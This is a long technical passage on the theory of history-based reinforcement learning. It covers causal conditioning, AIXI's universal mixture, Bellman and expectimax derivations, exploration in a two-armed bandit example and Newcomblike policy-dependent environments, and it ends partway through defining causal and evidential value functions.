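Information theorists needed the same distinction for communication channels with feedback, where the sender sees the channel's earlier outputs before choosing the next symbol. The sender's symbols correspond to actions and the channel's outputs to percepts. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) describes how James Massey, in a 1990 paper, factored the joint probability of inputs and outputs into a feedback term and a channel term. *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013) credits Gerhard Kramer with the double-bar notation, and *On directed information theory and Granger causality graphs* (2010) credits him with the term "causal conditioning".

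Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, define the probability of outputs $y_{1:n}$ causally conditioned on inputs $x_{1:n}$ as

$$P(y_{1:n}\,\|\,x_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(y_i\mid y_{<i},x_{1:i}).$$

Each factor uses the inputs up to time i, whereas ordinary conditioning on $x_{1:n}$ would use all n inputs in every factor. This is the product form of the chronological condition. The sum form appears as well, in *Extension of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for maximizing directed information* (2010), as a basic property of causal conditioning. In the notation for agents, Massey's split is

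$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})=\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where the first factor is the product of the policy's action probabilities. It conditions only on $e_{<t}$ because the agent chooses $a_t$ before it receives $e_t$.

Tsur and colleagues start from a joint distribution over inputs and outputs and derive the causally conditioned distribution from it. History-based reinforcement learning starts from the environment, which also gives percept probabilities for actions that a particular policy never takes.

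By the chain rule of probability, every joint distribution over alternating actions and percepts splits into two such factors. Records of a single policy therefore cannot refute the chronological condition. In an example by Tsur and colleagues, the inputs are independent fair coin tosses and each output equals the next input. The split treats each output as a coin toss that the next input copies, even though the example looks like the impossible environment. Over n steps, the directed information, Massey's measure of the flow from one sequence to another, is zero from inputs to outputs and n − 1 bits from outputs to later inputs. The chronological condition restricts how percepts respond when someone changes the actions or the policy.

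Judea Pearl's theory of causality describes such changes as interventions. An intervention on a variable replaces the mechanism that normally determines it with a chosen value and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged. Intervening on all the actions deletes the policy's factors from the history distribution and leaves ν(e‖a). Raginsky shows that Pearl's interventional distributions are the same as the "directed stochastic kernels" that Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter developed independently for channels with feedback.

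The average gap between observing the actions and intervening on them, measured by relative entropy, equals the directed information from earlier percepts to actions. For the player in the table, every reward sequence that can occur with the observed actions is twice as probable under observation as under intervention. This also holds when the second action is *b*, so the average gap is one bit, which is the information that the player's second action carries about the first reward. If the policy ignores its percepts, the gap is zero, and ν(e‖a) equals the ordinary conditional probability for every action sequence that the policy can produce.

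This match between causal conditioning and intervention requires that no hidden factor influences both the actions and the percepts. Suppose a friend can see whether the hot-and-cold machine is hot at the start, and signals the player to choose *a* if it is hot and *b* if it is cold. When players follow the signal, *a* gives a reward of 1 at the first step with probability 0.74. If someone supplies *a* regardless of the signal, the probability is 0.5. Anyone who estimated the effect of supplying *a* from a record that omits the signal would therefore get 0.74 instead of 0.5. History-based theory excludes this case because a policy's only input is the history, so the signal would have to be part of an observation. The machine's hidden state alone doesn't cause this problem, because it can influence the player only through the rewards.

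### Machines that read one action at a time

Hutter builds the condition into the machines that generate environments. The environment in his two-machine version is a chronological Turing machine, which reads one action and then writes one percept in each cycle. Its input and output tapes move in only one direction, so it cannot go back and change a percept after a later action arrives. Together with a policy machine, it produces exactly one sequence of actions and percepts, which ends early if either machine runs forever without writing its next symbol.

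A random environment corresponds to a probability distribution over deterministic chronological ones. The probability of $e_{1:t}$ given the actions $a_{1:t}$ is the total probability of all deterministic environments q that respond to these actions with these percepts:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}\nu(q).$$

Suppose that at one step of a slot machine, button *a* pays with probability 0.8 and button *b* with probability 0.6. One distribution that matches these probabilities assigns 0.6 to a machine on which both buttons pay, 0.2 to one on which only *a* pays, and 0.2 to one on which neither pays. Another treats the buttons as independent and assigns 0.48 to both paying, 0.32 to only *a*, 0.12 to only *b*, and 0.08 to neither. Both distributions describe the same environment, because the player can press only one button at that step and never learns what the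 other would have paid.

### Two constructions of the universal mixture

AIXI's mixture ξ has two standard constructions. The first is the weighted sum, introduced earlier, of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. The second is the sum over programs in AIXI's one-line formula. This sum is the probability that a universal chronological machine U outputs the given percepts in response to the actions when fair coin tosses determine its program bits. Wyeth and Hutter specify that U reads only the actions up to time t before it produces $e_t$. This restriction makes the sum satisfy the chronological condition.

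The two constructions agree up to a constant factor, meaning each is at least a fixed positive multiple of the other for all actions and percepts. The sum over programs is itself a lower semicomputable chronological semimeasure, so it belongs to the class, and the mixture is at least this sum multiplied by its prior weight. Conversely, each environment ν in the class has a program that turns further random bits into percepts with the probabilities that ν assigns. The probability that the random bits begin with this program is, up to a constant factor, the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ of ν in the mixture. Adding these contributions over all ν shows that the sum over programs is at least a fixed multiple of the mixture.

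Agreement up to a constant is weaker than equality, so agents that use the two versions can choose different actions when the expected rewards are close. It matters less for the standard theorem on prediction. Veness and colleagues prove that for any supplied action sequence and any number of steps n,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{e_k}\big(\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)-\xi(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\big)^2\Big]\le\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)},$$

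where the expectation is over percepts from the true environment μ. If another predictor is always at least c times ξ, the bound grows by only ln(1/c). In the two-slot-machine example, each environment has prior weight ½, so the total expected squared error is at most ln 2, or about 0.69, however long the player continues. If environment 1 is the true one and the player starts with *a*, the first prediction alone contributes 0.125.

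The proof relies on the chronological condition. It first bounds each squared error by the relative entropy between the two one-step predictions. To add these entropies, it rewrites the probability of the first k percepts as a sum over all continuations to step n. The sum form allows this because the actions after step k do not affect the first k percepts. The product form then combines the one-step entropies into the relative entropy between μ and ξ over the whole sequence, which is at most ln(1/w(μ)) because ξ is at least w(μ) times μ.

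### Computing the whole and computing the conditionals

AIXI's class requires $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ to be lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can approximate it from below. One could instead require this of each conditional $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. Leike points out that the second requirement implies the first but not the reverse. A program can multiply rising estimates of the conditionals to get rising estimates of their product, but to recover a conditional it has to divide one estimate by another. Suppose the current estimates are 0.3 for $e_{1:t}$ and 0.4 for $e_{<t}$, which gives a ratio of 0.75. If the second estimate later rises to 0.6 while the first stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.5. The program therefore cannot treat 0.75 as a lower bound on the conditional.

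Only semimeasures whose probabilities add up to less than one can satisfy the first requirement and fail the second. When the probabilities add up to one, subtracting from one the rising estimates for all other percept sequences of the same length gives a falling upper bound on the probability of the remaining sequence. With this bound and the sequence's own rising estimate, a program can compute each probability to any desired accuracy, and therefore every ratio with a positive denominator.

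The weaker requirement allows ξ to belong to its own class. A program can list the environments in the class and add up rising estimates of their weighted probabilities, so ξ as a whole is lower semicomputable. This argument does not cover the conditionals of ξ, which are ratios. Wyeth and Hutter note that a semimeasure can be lower semicomputable even when its conditionals are not, as a diagonal argument shows for the universal distribution over joint histories. An environment derived from a joint distribution over actions and percepts may therefore fall outside AIXI's class, though Wyeth and Hutter found it harder to construct a clear example.

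## How an external policy makes values and Bellman equations well defined

The chronological condition ensures that a policy and an environment together produce a probability distribution over histories of any finite length. The value of a policy is its expected reward under this distribution, and planning is the search for the policy with the highest value. Value and planning also require the external policy assumption, which is that the policy chooses the actions taken and that the same environment function holds for all policies. The derivations use these two parts of the assumption at different points.

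### From finite to infinite histories

The history distribution $\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})$ is a product of policy terms and environment terms, and it is consistent across history lengths. If the interaction has a last step, these probabilities are enough to define the expected total reward. If the interaction never ends, the total discounted reward depends on the whole infinite history, and a single infinite history usually has probability zero. Suppose a player always chooses *a* on a slot machine where *a* pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Every infinite sequence of rewards has probability zero, but the long-run average reward is 0.8 with probability one. No finite history is enough to determine whether the average converges to 0.8, so the product formula alone does not give this event a probability.

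An extension theorem provides the probability measure on infinite histories. Kolmogorov's theorem shows that exactly one such measure matches a consistent set of probabilities for finite histories. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds the measure from one-step rules, here π and ν in alternation. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025), which adds the theorem to the library of the proof checker Lean, describes it as composing such rules infinitely many times. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assigns each finite history's probability to the set of all infinite histories that begin with it, then applies Carathéodory's extension theorem. When actions and percepts come from finite sets, all three theorems give the same measure.

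RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* states the result for finite Markov decision processes (MDPs). For every policy, including those that use the whole history, there is a measure under which the actions follow the policy and the next states follow the transition probabilities. Any two such measures give the same distribution over trajectories, so an environment determines a distribution over histories only once a policy is fixed. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) relies on the same theorem for decisions with several objectives.

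A semimeasure needs one more step, because the interaction may stop. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* adds the finite histories to the set of possible outcomes and proves that exactly one probability measure on the larger set agrees with the semimeasure. The missing probability at a history becomes the probability of stopping there. In the paper's example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If rewards have weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, always choosing action 1 has value 1. Always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, but it would have value 2 if the interaction could not end.

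### Value and the Bellman equation

Let $\gamma_k\ge 0$ be the weight of the reward at step k, and let the weights have a finite sum. Leike defines the value of π in ν after the history $h_{<t}$ as

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h_{<t}\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k,$$

where the expectation uses the measure from π and ν. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. If π would never produce $h_{<t}$, conditioning on it means dividing zero by zero. The value still makes sense if the interaction starts at $h_{<t}$ and continues with π and ν, since both functions have an output for every history.

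To make the derivation easier to follow, we use a last step $m$, weight all rewards equally and do not divide by $\Gamma_t$, so value is expected total reward. A dagger marks each line that uses the external policy assumption.

$$\begin{aligned}
V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})&=\sum_{a_t,e_t,\ldots,a_m,e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\prod_{k=t}^{m}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)&&(1)\ \dagger\\
&=\sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\sum_{a_{t+1},\ldots,e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\prod_{k=t+1}^{m}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)&&(2)\\
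&=\sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big(r_t+V_\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})\big)&&(3)\ \dagger
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 is the expectation written out, with each action weighted by the probability that π assigns to it. This is correct only if π chooses the actions. Line 2 moves the first two factors to the front, which the chronological condition allows because it ensures that the probability of $e_t$ does not depend on later actions. In line 3, the remaining probabilities sum to one, so $r_t$ appears once. The sum over the later rewards has the form of line 1, starting one step later, so it equals the value of π after $h_{1:t}$, provided π is still choosing the actions at that point.

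Line 3 is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. With discounting and division by $\Gamma_t$, the bracket becomes $(\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V_\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}))/\Gamma_t$. So far we have used only the half of the assumption about who chooses the actions. If the environment function differed from policy to policy, all three lines would still hold with the version for π substituted.

The other half becomes necessary with the action value, the expected reward from taking action *a* now and following π afterwards:

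$$Q_\nu^\pi(h_{<t},a)=\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a)\,\big(r_t+V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}ae_t)\big).\quad\dagger$$

An agent that takes *a* at the current step and follows π afterwards is in general using a different policy from π. The formula evaluates this other policy with the same ν.

### From Bellman's equation to expectimax

The optimal value $V_\nu^*(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy has after $h_{<t}$. With finitely many actions, percepts and steps, there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare, so a best one exists. (An infinite future needs a further argument.) Taking the maximum of line 3 over policies gives

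$$\begin{aligned}
V_\nu^*(h_{<t})&=\max_\pi\sum_{a_t}\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big(r_t+V_\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})\big)&&(4)\ \dagger\\
&=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big(r_t+\max_\pi V_\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})\big)&&(5)\ \dagger\\
&=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big(r_t+V_\nu^*(h_{1:t})\big)&&(6)\\
&=\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\prod_{k=t}^{m}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)&&(7)
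\end{aligned}$$

Line 4 compares all policies in the same ν. Line 5 replaces the search over whole policies with a choice of one action and a separate search after each percept. This is valid for two reasons. First, an average of action values never exceeds the largest of them, so the agent can choose $a_t$ without randomizing and lose no value. Second, a policy sets its choice after each history separately, so the search can optimize each choice without restricting the others.

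The derivation relies on the external policy assumption mainly in line 5. Changing what the policy would do after one percept must not affect the probability of that percept or the values after all other percepts. Line 6, the Bellman optimality equation, then follows from the definition of $V_\nu^*$. Line 7 applies it repeatedly until step m and moves the probabilities inward, which gives the expectimax formula, named for its alternating expectations and maxima. Replacing ν with the mixture ξ gives AIXI's rule.

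Lines 3 and 7 also rely on probabilities that sum to one. For a semimeasure, the value depends on whether a reward counts as soon as it arrives or only if the interaction lasts until step m. Leike's "recursive" value multiplies each reward by the probabilities up to its own step, so the reward counts immediately. Line 7 and AIXI's one-line formula multiply all rewards by the probability of a complete history. Suppose two steps remain, and action *a* gives a reward of 1 and then freezes the machine, while action *b* gives no reward now but guarantees 0.5 at the next step. The recursive value is 1 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so *a* is optimal. Under line 7, *b* is optimal because it is still worth 0.5, while *a* is worth 0 because no history that begins with it reaches a second percept.

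### What the equation determines

In an MDP with finitely many states, the Bellman equation for a memoryless policy (one that looks only at the current state) gives one equation per state, and each state's value appears in the equations of the states that lead to it. RL Theory shows that this system has exactly one solution under geometric discounting, where each step's reward has γ times the weight of the one before. If two guesses at the values differ by at most d in every state, putting both into the right-hand side averages their differences and multiplies them by γ, so the results differ by at most γd. Repeating this shrinks any error toward zero, and with γ = 0.9, ten rounds reduce it to at most 35% of its original size. The same argument works for the optimality equation, and a policy that always picks an action with the highest value on that equation's right-hand side is optimal.

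In a general environment, the history takes the place of the state, and no history occurs twice. Hutter therefore finds the explicit formula in line 7 more natural than a "pseudo-recursive" equation. The equation can be solved by working backwards from the last step, after which future reward is zero. If there is no last step, the equation also allows false solutions. Adding $c\gamma^{-t}$ to the true value at every step t, for any nonzero constant c, gives another solution, because the factor γ on the right cancels the extra growth from t to t + 1. These solutions grow without limit, so requiring bounded values excludes them. They cannot arise in a finite MDP, because a state has the same value whenever the agent visits it.

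### Why the agent's own action is no evidence

For any history that π can produce, Bayes' rule gives each environment ν the posterior weight

$$\begin{aligned}
w(\nu\mid h_{1:t})&=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu^\pi(h_{1:t})}{\sum_\rho w(\rho)\,\rho^\pi(h_{1:t})}\\
&=\frac{w(\nu)\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\sum_\rho w(\rho)\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\,\rho(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}\quad\dagger\\
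&=\frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})}.
\end{aligned}$$

The policy's factor $\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})$ is the same in every term of the sum, so it cancels. Now suppose the agent has chosen $a_t$ but has not yet received $e_t$. Compared with the moment before the choice, the numerator and every term of the denominator gain the same factor $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$, and hence

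$$w(\nu\mid h_{<t}a_t)=w(\nu\mid h_{<t}).$$

The choice affects the posterior only through the percept that follows it.

The proof fails if the action probabilities depend on which environment is the true one. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A system learns the joint distribution of the expert's choices and their outcomes without seeing what the expert knows. This distribution gives each box probability ½, so when the system has to choose for itself, it picks one at random. If it then conditions on its own pick as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, although the correct probability is still ½.

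Ortega and colleagues remove the error by treating the system's own action as an intervention, which deletes the action's probability from Bayes' rule. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) had derived the same kind of posterior, with factors only for observations. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) explains that the agent sets its actions itself, so they give it no information about the environment. Standard reinforcement learning reaches the same result without causal language because, as Ortega and colleagues point out, its models use an action only as an index that selects one distribution over percepts from a family.

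Some theories are deliberately designed without the cancellation. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts actions and percepts from a single universal distribution. When this agent takes an action, hypotheses that gave that action a high probability gain weight before the next percept arrives.

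### Values under a mixture

For any policy π, the history distribution of the mixture is the weighted average of the history distributions of its members, $\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu^\pi$. After a history, the posterior weights replace the prior weights. Since an expectation under an average of distributions is the average of the expectations,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).\quad\dagger$$

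The value of a fixed policy is therefore linear in the environment. The dagger marks the requirement that the policy be the same in every term. The weights do not depend on π, because of the cancellation just proved, so two policies that reach the same history can be compared using the same weights.

Optimal value obeys an inequality instead. Let $\pi_\xi^*$ be the best policy for the mixture. Then

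$$V_\xi^*(h_{<t})=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V_\nu^{\pi_\xi^*}(h_{<t})\le\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,V_\nu^*(h_{<t}),$$

because no policy does better in ν than the best policy for ν. The optimal value is thus convex in the environment. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, calls linearity and convexity crucial, and loosely reads the second as saying that mixing can never improve performance. The difference between the two sides is what the agent should be willing to pay, in reward, to learn the true environment before it acts.

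### When exploration pays

The two slot machines illustrate this numerically. Button *a* pays 1 with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.3 in environment 2, and *b* pays 1 with probability 0.6 in both. There is no discounting. Let p be the current probability of environment 1, which starts at ½. With one step left, *a* has expected value 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, and *b* has expected value 0.6. The optimal value is the larger of the two. It is constant up to p = 0.6 and then increases linearly, so it is convex in p, as the inequality requires.

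Pressing *a* at p = ½ pays with probability 0.55. The posterior probability of environment 1 is then

$$\frac{½\times 0.8}{0.55}=\frac{8}{11}\ \text{ if } a \text{ pays},\qquad \frac{½\times 0.2}{0.45}=\frac{2}{9}\ \text{ if it does not}.$$

Pressing *b* leaves the posterior at ½ whether or not it pays.

With two steps left, a player who starts with *b* learns nothing and chooses *b* again, for a total of 1.2. A player who starts with *a* can use the result. If *a* paid, it is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × 8/11 ≈ 0.664 on the last step, which beats *b*. If it did not pay, *b* is better. The total is

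$$0.55+0.55\times 0.664+0.45\times 0.6\approx 1.185.$$

The information raises the expected reward on the last step from 0.6 to 0.635, but the first press of *a* gives up 0.05 in expected reward, so it is better to start with *b*.

With three steps left, the player can use the information twice. If the first press of *a* pays, p is 8/11 with two steps to go. Pressing *a* again then gives 0.664 immediately. If it pays a second time, p rises to 64/73 and *a* is worth 0.738 on the last step. If it fails, p falls to 16/37 and *b* is worth 0.6. These two steps together are worth about 1.3555, compared with 1.264 for pressing *b* and then *a*. If the first press of *a* fails, the player does best to press *b* twice, for 1.2. Starting with *a* is therefore worth

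$$0.55+0.55\times 1.3555+0.45\times 1.2\approx 1.8355,$$

while starting with *b* is worth 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. The player should explore.

The best plan is to press *a* until it first fails and then press *b*. By linearity, the plan's value in the mixture must be the average of its values in the two environments, which provides a check.

| plan for three steps | environment 1 | environment 2 | average at p = ½ |
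|---|---|---|---|
| always *b* | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| *a* until it first fails, then *b* | 2.288 | 1.383 | 1.8355 |
| the best plan for each environment, if the player knows which it is | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The exploring plan gains 0.488 over *b* in environment 1 and loses 0.417 in environment 2. Its expected value is still about 0.26 below an informed player's.

The more steps remain, the less sure of environment 1 the player has to be before *a* is worth trying. The threshold for p is 0.60 with one step left, 0.52 with two and about 0.46 with three. The prior of ½ lies between the last two thresholds, so the best first action changes when the number of steps goes from two to three.

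The order of the maxima and sums in expectimax affects the result. A player who had to fix all three buttons in advance could expect 0.55 from each *a* and 0.6 from each *b*, so the best fixed sequence is *b* three times, for an expected total of 1.8. Choosing later actions after seeing earlier rewards raises this by 0.0355.

### Actions the policy never takes

To conclude that *a* is the better first action, the player has to know what would follow each button. The environment function provides this, since $\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ has a value for every history and every action, including actions that the policy never takes. A joint distribution over actions and percepts may have no such value. Recovering the probability of a percept from it means computing

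$$\nu^\pi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\nu^\pi(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\nu^\pi(h_{<t}a_t)},$$

and if π gives $a_t$ probability zero, this is zero divided by zero.

The gap can hide differences between environments. A player who always presses *b* produces the same history distribution in both environments, with a reward probability of 0.6 at every step, so the joint distribution can't distinguish them. But over three steps, an informed player has an expected total reward of 2.4 in environment 1 and 1.8 in environment 2. The problem is severe for a deterministic agent, because after every history it gives probability zero to all actions except one.

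One remedy is to require positive probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter impose this condition when they turn a joint distribution into an environment, and the universal distribution satisfies it. If a policy gives every action a positive probability after every history, dividing its history distribution by the probability of the action recovers ν wherever the history can occur. Without such a condition, changing the percept probabilities after an action of probability zero would leave the joint distribution the same but could change the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation.

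The same distinction applies to histories that the policy never reaches. As Leike notes, a policy with the highest possible value at the start takes optimal actions after every history it can reach. After any other history, it can do anything without lowering that value. His definition of an optimal policy is stricter and requires the highest value after every history. A player with two steps left who presses *b* first has the optimal value of 1.2 whatever the policy prescribes after *a*. To be optimal in the strict sense, the policy must also prescribe *a* again if *a* has just given a reward, and *b* if it has not.

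## Environments that respond to the policy itself

The Bellman optimality equation compares all policies in one environment function ν. This comparison can go wrong when the environment responds to the policy as well as to the actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a test car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen. Careful days may give better results, with fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But if a manufacturer makes all its cars careful, other drivers learn this and start cutting them off, so the test no longer predicts how well careful driving works.

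### One environment function for each policy

A policy-dependent environment is a family of environment functions $\nu_\pi$, one for each policy π. An agent that follows π receives percepts with probabilities $\nu_\pi(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$, and its value is

$$V(\pi)=V_{\nu_\pi}^{\pi}.$$

*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the same kind of family for MDPs. Each member can satisfy the chronological condition, so each policy has a valid history distribution and a value. The external policy assumption fails if the members differ.

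An environment can respond to the policy without responding to future actions. In the impossible environment $e_1=a_2$, a policy that chose the opposite of the first percept left no consistent history. Suppose instead that the machine simulates the policy to find the action it would choose after a first percept of 0, and outputs that action as the first percept. The same policy would choose 1 after 0, so the first percept is 1 and the second action is 0. There is no contradiction, because the machine predicted the action for a situation that did not occur. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study environments that simulate the agent in this way in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*.

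A predictor that uses only past actions is an ordinary environment. In the earlier guessing game, for example, the opponent guesses whichever choice the player has made more often. A player who knows this rule, including how the opponent breaks ties, can win every round without randomizing. Now suppose the opponent has the player's program and samples its guess from the program's action probabilities for the current round. The player can then expect at most ½ per round, and knowing the past no longer helps.

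### Three one-step examples

The following examples have one step and two actions, *a* and *b*, and the policy chooses *a* with probability p.

| | expected reward of *a* | expected reward of *b* | value of the policy | best p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 10p | 10p + 5 | 5 + 5p | 1 |
| mismatch game | 1 − p | p | 2p(1 − p) | ½ |
| game with a jump | 1 − p, but 0 if p = 0 | 1 − p, but 0 if p = 0 | 1 − p, but 0 if p = 0 | none |

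The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. In Bell and colleagues' version, the prizes are 10 and 5 instead of $1,000,000 and $1,000, and if the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor also expects that choice with probability p.

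A learner that assumes a fixed environment finds that *b*, taking both boxes, yields a reward 5 higher than *a* at every value of p. It shifts toward *b*, which lowers the rewards of both actions, and ends up with 5. An optimizer that compares whole policies chooses p = 1 and gets 10. Bell and colleagues note that the optimal policy does not satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. At p = 1 its value is 10, but the maximum on the right-hand side is 15, the reward for taking both boxes when the predictor expects one-boxing.

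The conflict disappears if the predictor gets every action right with a fixed probability, such as 0.99. The agent then finds the million with probability 0.99 when it takes one box and 0.01 when it takes both, regardless of its policy. This is an ordinary bandit problem, and a standard learner takes one box. Bell and colleagues consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities of its choices.

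In the mismatch game, the environment samples a prediction from the policy and gives a reward of 1 if the action differs from it. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* both get 0, while tossing a fair coin gets ½. No fixed one-step environment produces these values. If *a* and *b* have fixed expected rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, the value is $p\,r_a+(1-p)\,r_b$, which is a straight line in p, and a straight line that is 0 at both ends is 0 everywhere. (In Newcomb's problem the value is a straight line, so a bandit that pays 10 for *a* and 5 for *b* gives every policy the same value.)

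The earlier argument that an agent never needs to randomize fails here. At p = 0.3, action *a* has an expected reward of 0.7, which is more than the policy's value of 0.42. The argument requires *a* to keep that expected reward when the agent switches to always choosing *a*. But the switch also changes the prediction, so the new policy's value is 0.

The game with a jump has no best policy. Choosing *a* with probability 0.1 gives an expected reward of 0.9 and choosing it with probability 0.01 gives 0.99, but never choosing it gives 0. Bell and colleagues observe that an optimal policy always exists if transitions and rewards depend continuously on the policy. They expect continuity in many realistic cases, because an environment that estimates action probabilities by running the agent's program responds continuously to those probabilities. For example, suppose a machine runs the policy 101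 times and gives a reward of 1 if the first 100 runs include at least one *a* and the last run gives *b*. If the policy chooses *a* with probability $p$, its value is $(1-(1-p)^{100})(1-p)$, which has a maximum of about 0.945 at p ≈ 0.045.

### What value-based learners converge to

Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as an MDP whose transitions and rewards can also depend on the policy. They study learners, such as Q-learning and SARSA, that estimate the value of each action in each state and mostly choose actions with high estimates.

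The main result is that such a learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy, which takes only actions with the highest expected reward when the environment responds to that same policy. The proof assumes that the learner becomes greedy over time and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the limit policy took a worse action with positive probability, the learner would eventually estimate that action to be worse and stop taking it.

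A strongly ratifiable policy exists whenever the process is continuous, but it need not be optimal. In Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to always take both boxes, which is not optimal. In the mismatch game, the only one is to flip a fair coin, which is optimal. A coordination game against an opponent who uses the same policy can have three strongly ratifiable policies. If both players get 2 for matching on *a*, 1 for matching on *b* and 0 otherwise, the three are to always choose *a*, to always choose *b*, and to choose *a* with probability ⅓ and *b* otherwise. Their values are 2, 1 and ⅔ respectively, and the theorem does not determine which of them a learner reaches.

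If the learner stops exploring, its estimates have to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking. The limit policy then satisfies the weaker condition that all the actions it takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing, so a learner could settle on taking one box because it no longer tries taking both.

Some learners cannot converge. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate except for a small probability ε of exploring, which shrinks over time. In the mismatch game its policy never approaches a fair coin flip, so it cannot converge if it explores forever. A softmax learner changes its probabilities gradually as the estimates change, so it can approach a mixed policy. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action game, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy chooses all three actions equally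 often and the learner moves away whenever it gets close to that policy. They prove that a softmax learner whose randomness decreases slowly almost surely fails to converge in this game.

In Bell and colleagues' experiments, softmax learners converged in a mismatch game with unequal payoffs, provided the randomness decreased slowly enough. Learning did not converge in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss gives a reward of −10, a win gives a reward of 1, and the opponent chooses its moves with the learner's own probabilities. With ε-greedy learners, even the share of rounds in which they played rock kept oscillating, with longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that neither kind of learner converges in this game.

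### Causal and evidential values

An agent that already has a model of its situation can plan instead of learning by trial and error. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider models with a hidden state s that can influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. The agent has a joint distribution P over hidden states, actions and percepts, and for a deterministic policy π and a last step m, its value function has the form

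$$V^\pi(h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{e_t}P_{\text{next}}(e_t)\,\big(r_t+V^\pi(h_{1:t})\big).$$

There are three versions, which differ in the probability they use for the next percept:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{causal:}\quad &P_{\text{next}}(e_t)=\sum_s P(s\mid h_{<t})\,P(e_t\mid s,h_{<t}a_t)\\
\text{action-evidential:}\quad &P_{\text{next}}(e_t)=\sum_s P(s\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,P(e_t\mid s,h_{<t}a_t)\\
\text{policy-evidential:}\quad &P_{\text{next}}(e_t)=\sum_s P(s\mid h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})\,P(e_t\mid s,h_{<t},\pi_{t:m})
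\end{aligned}$$

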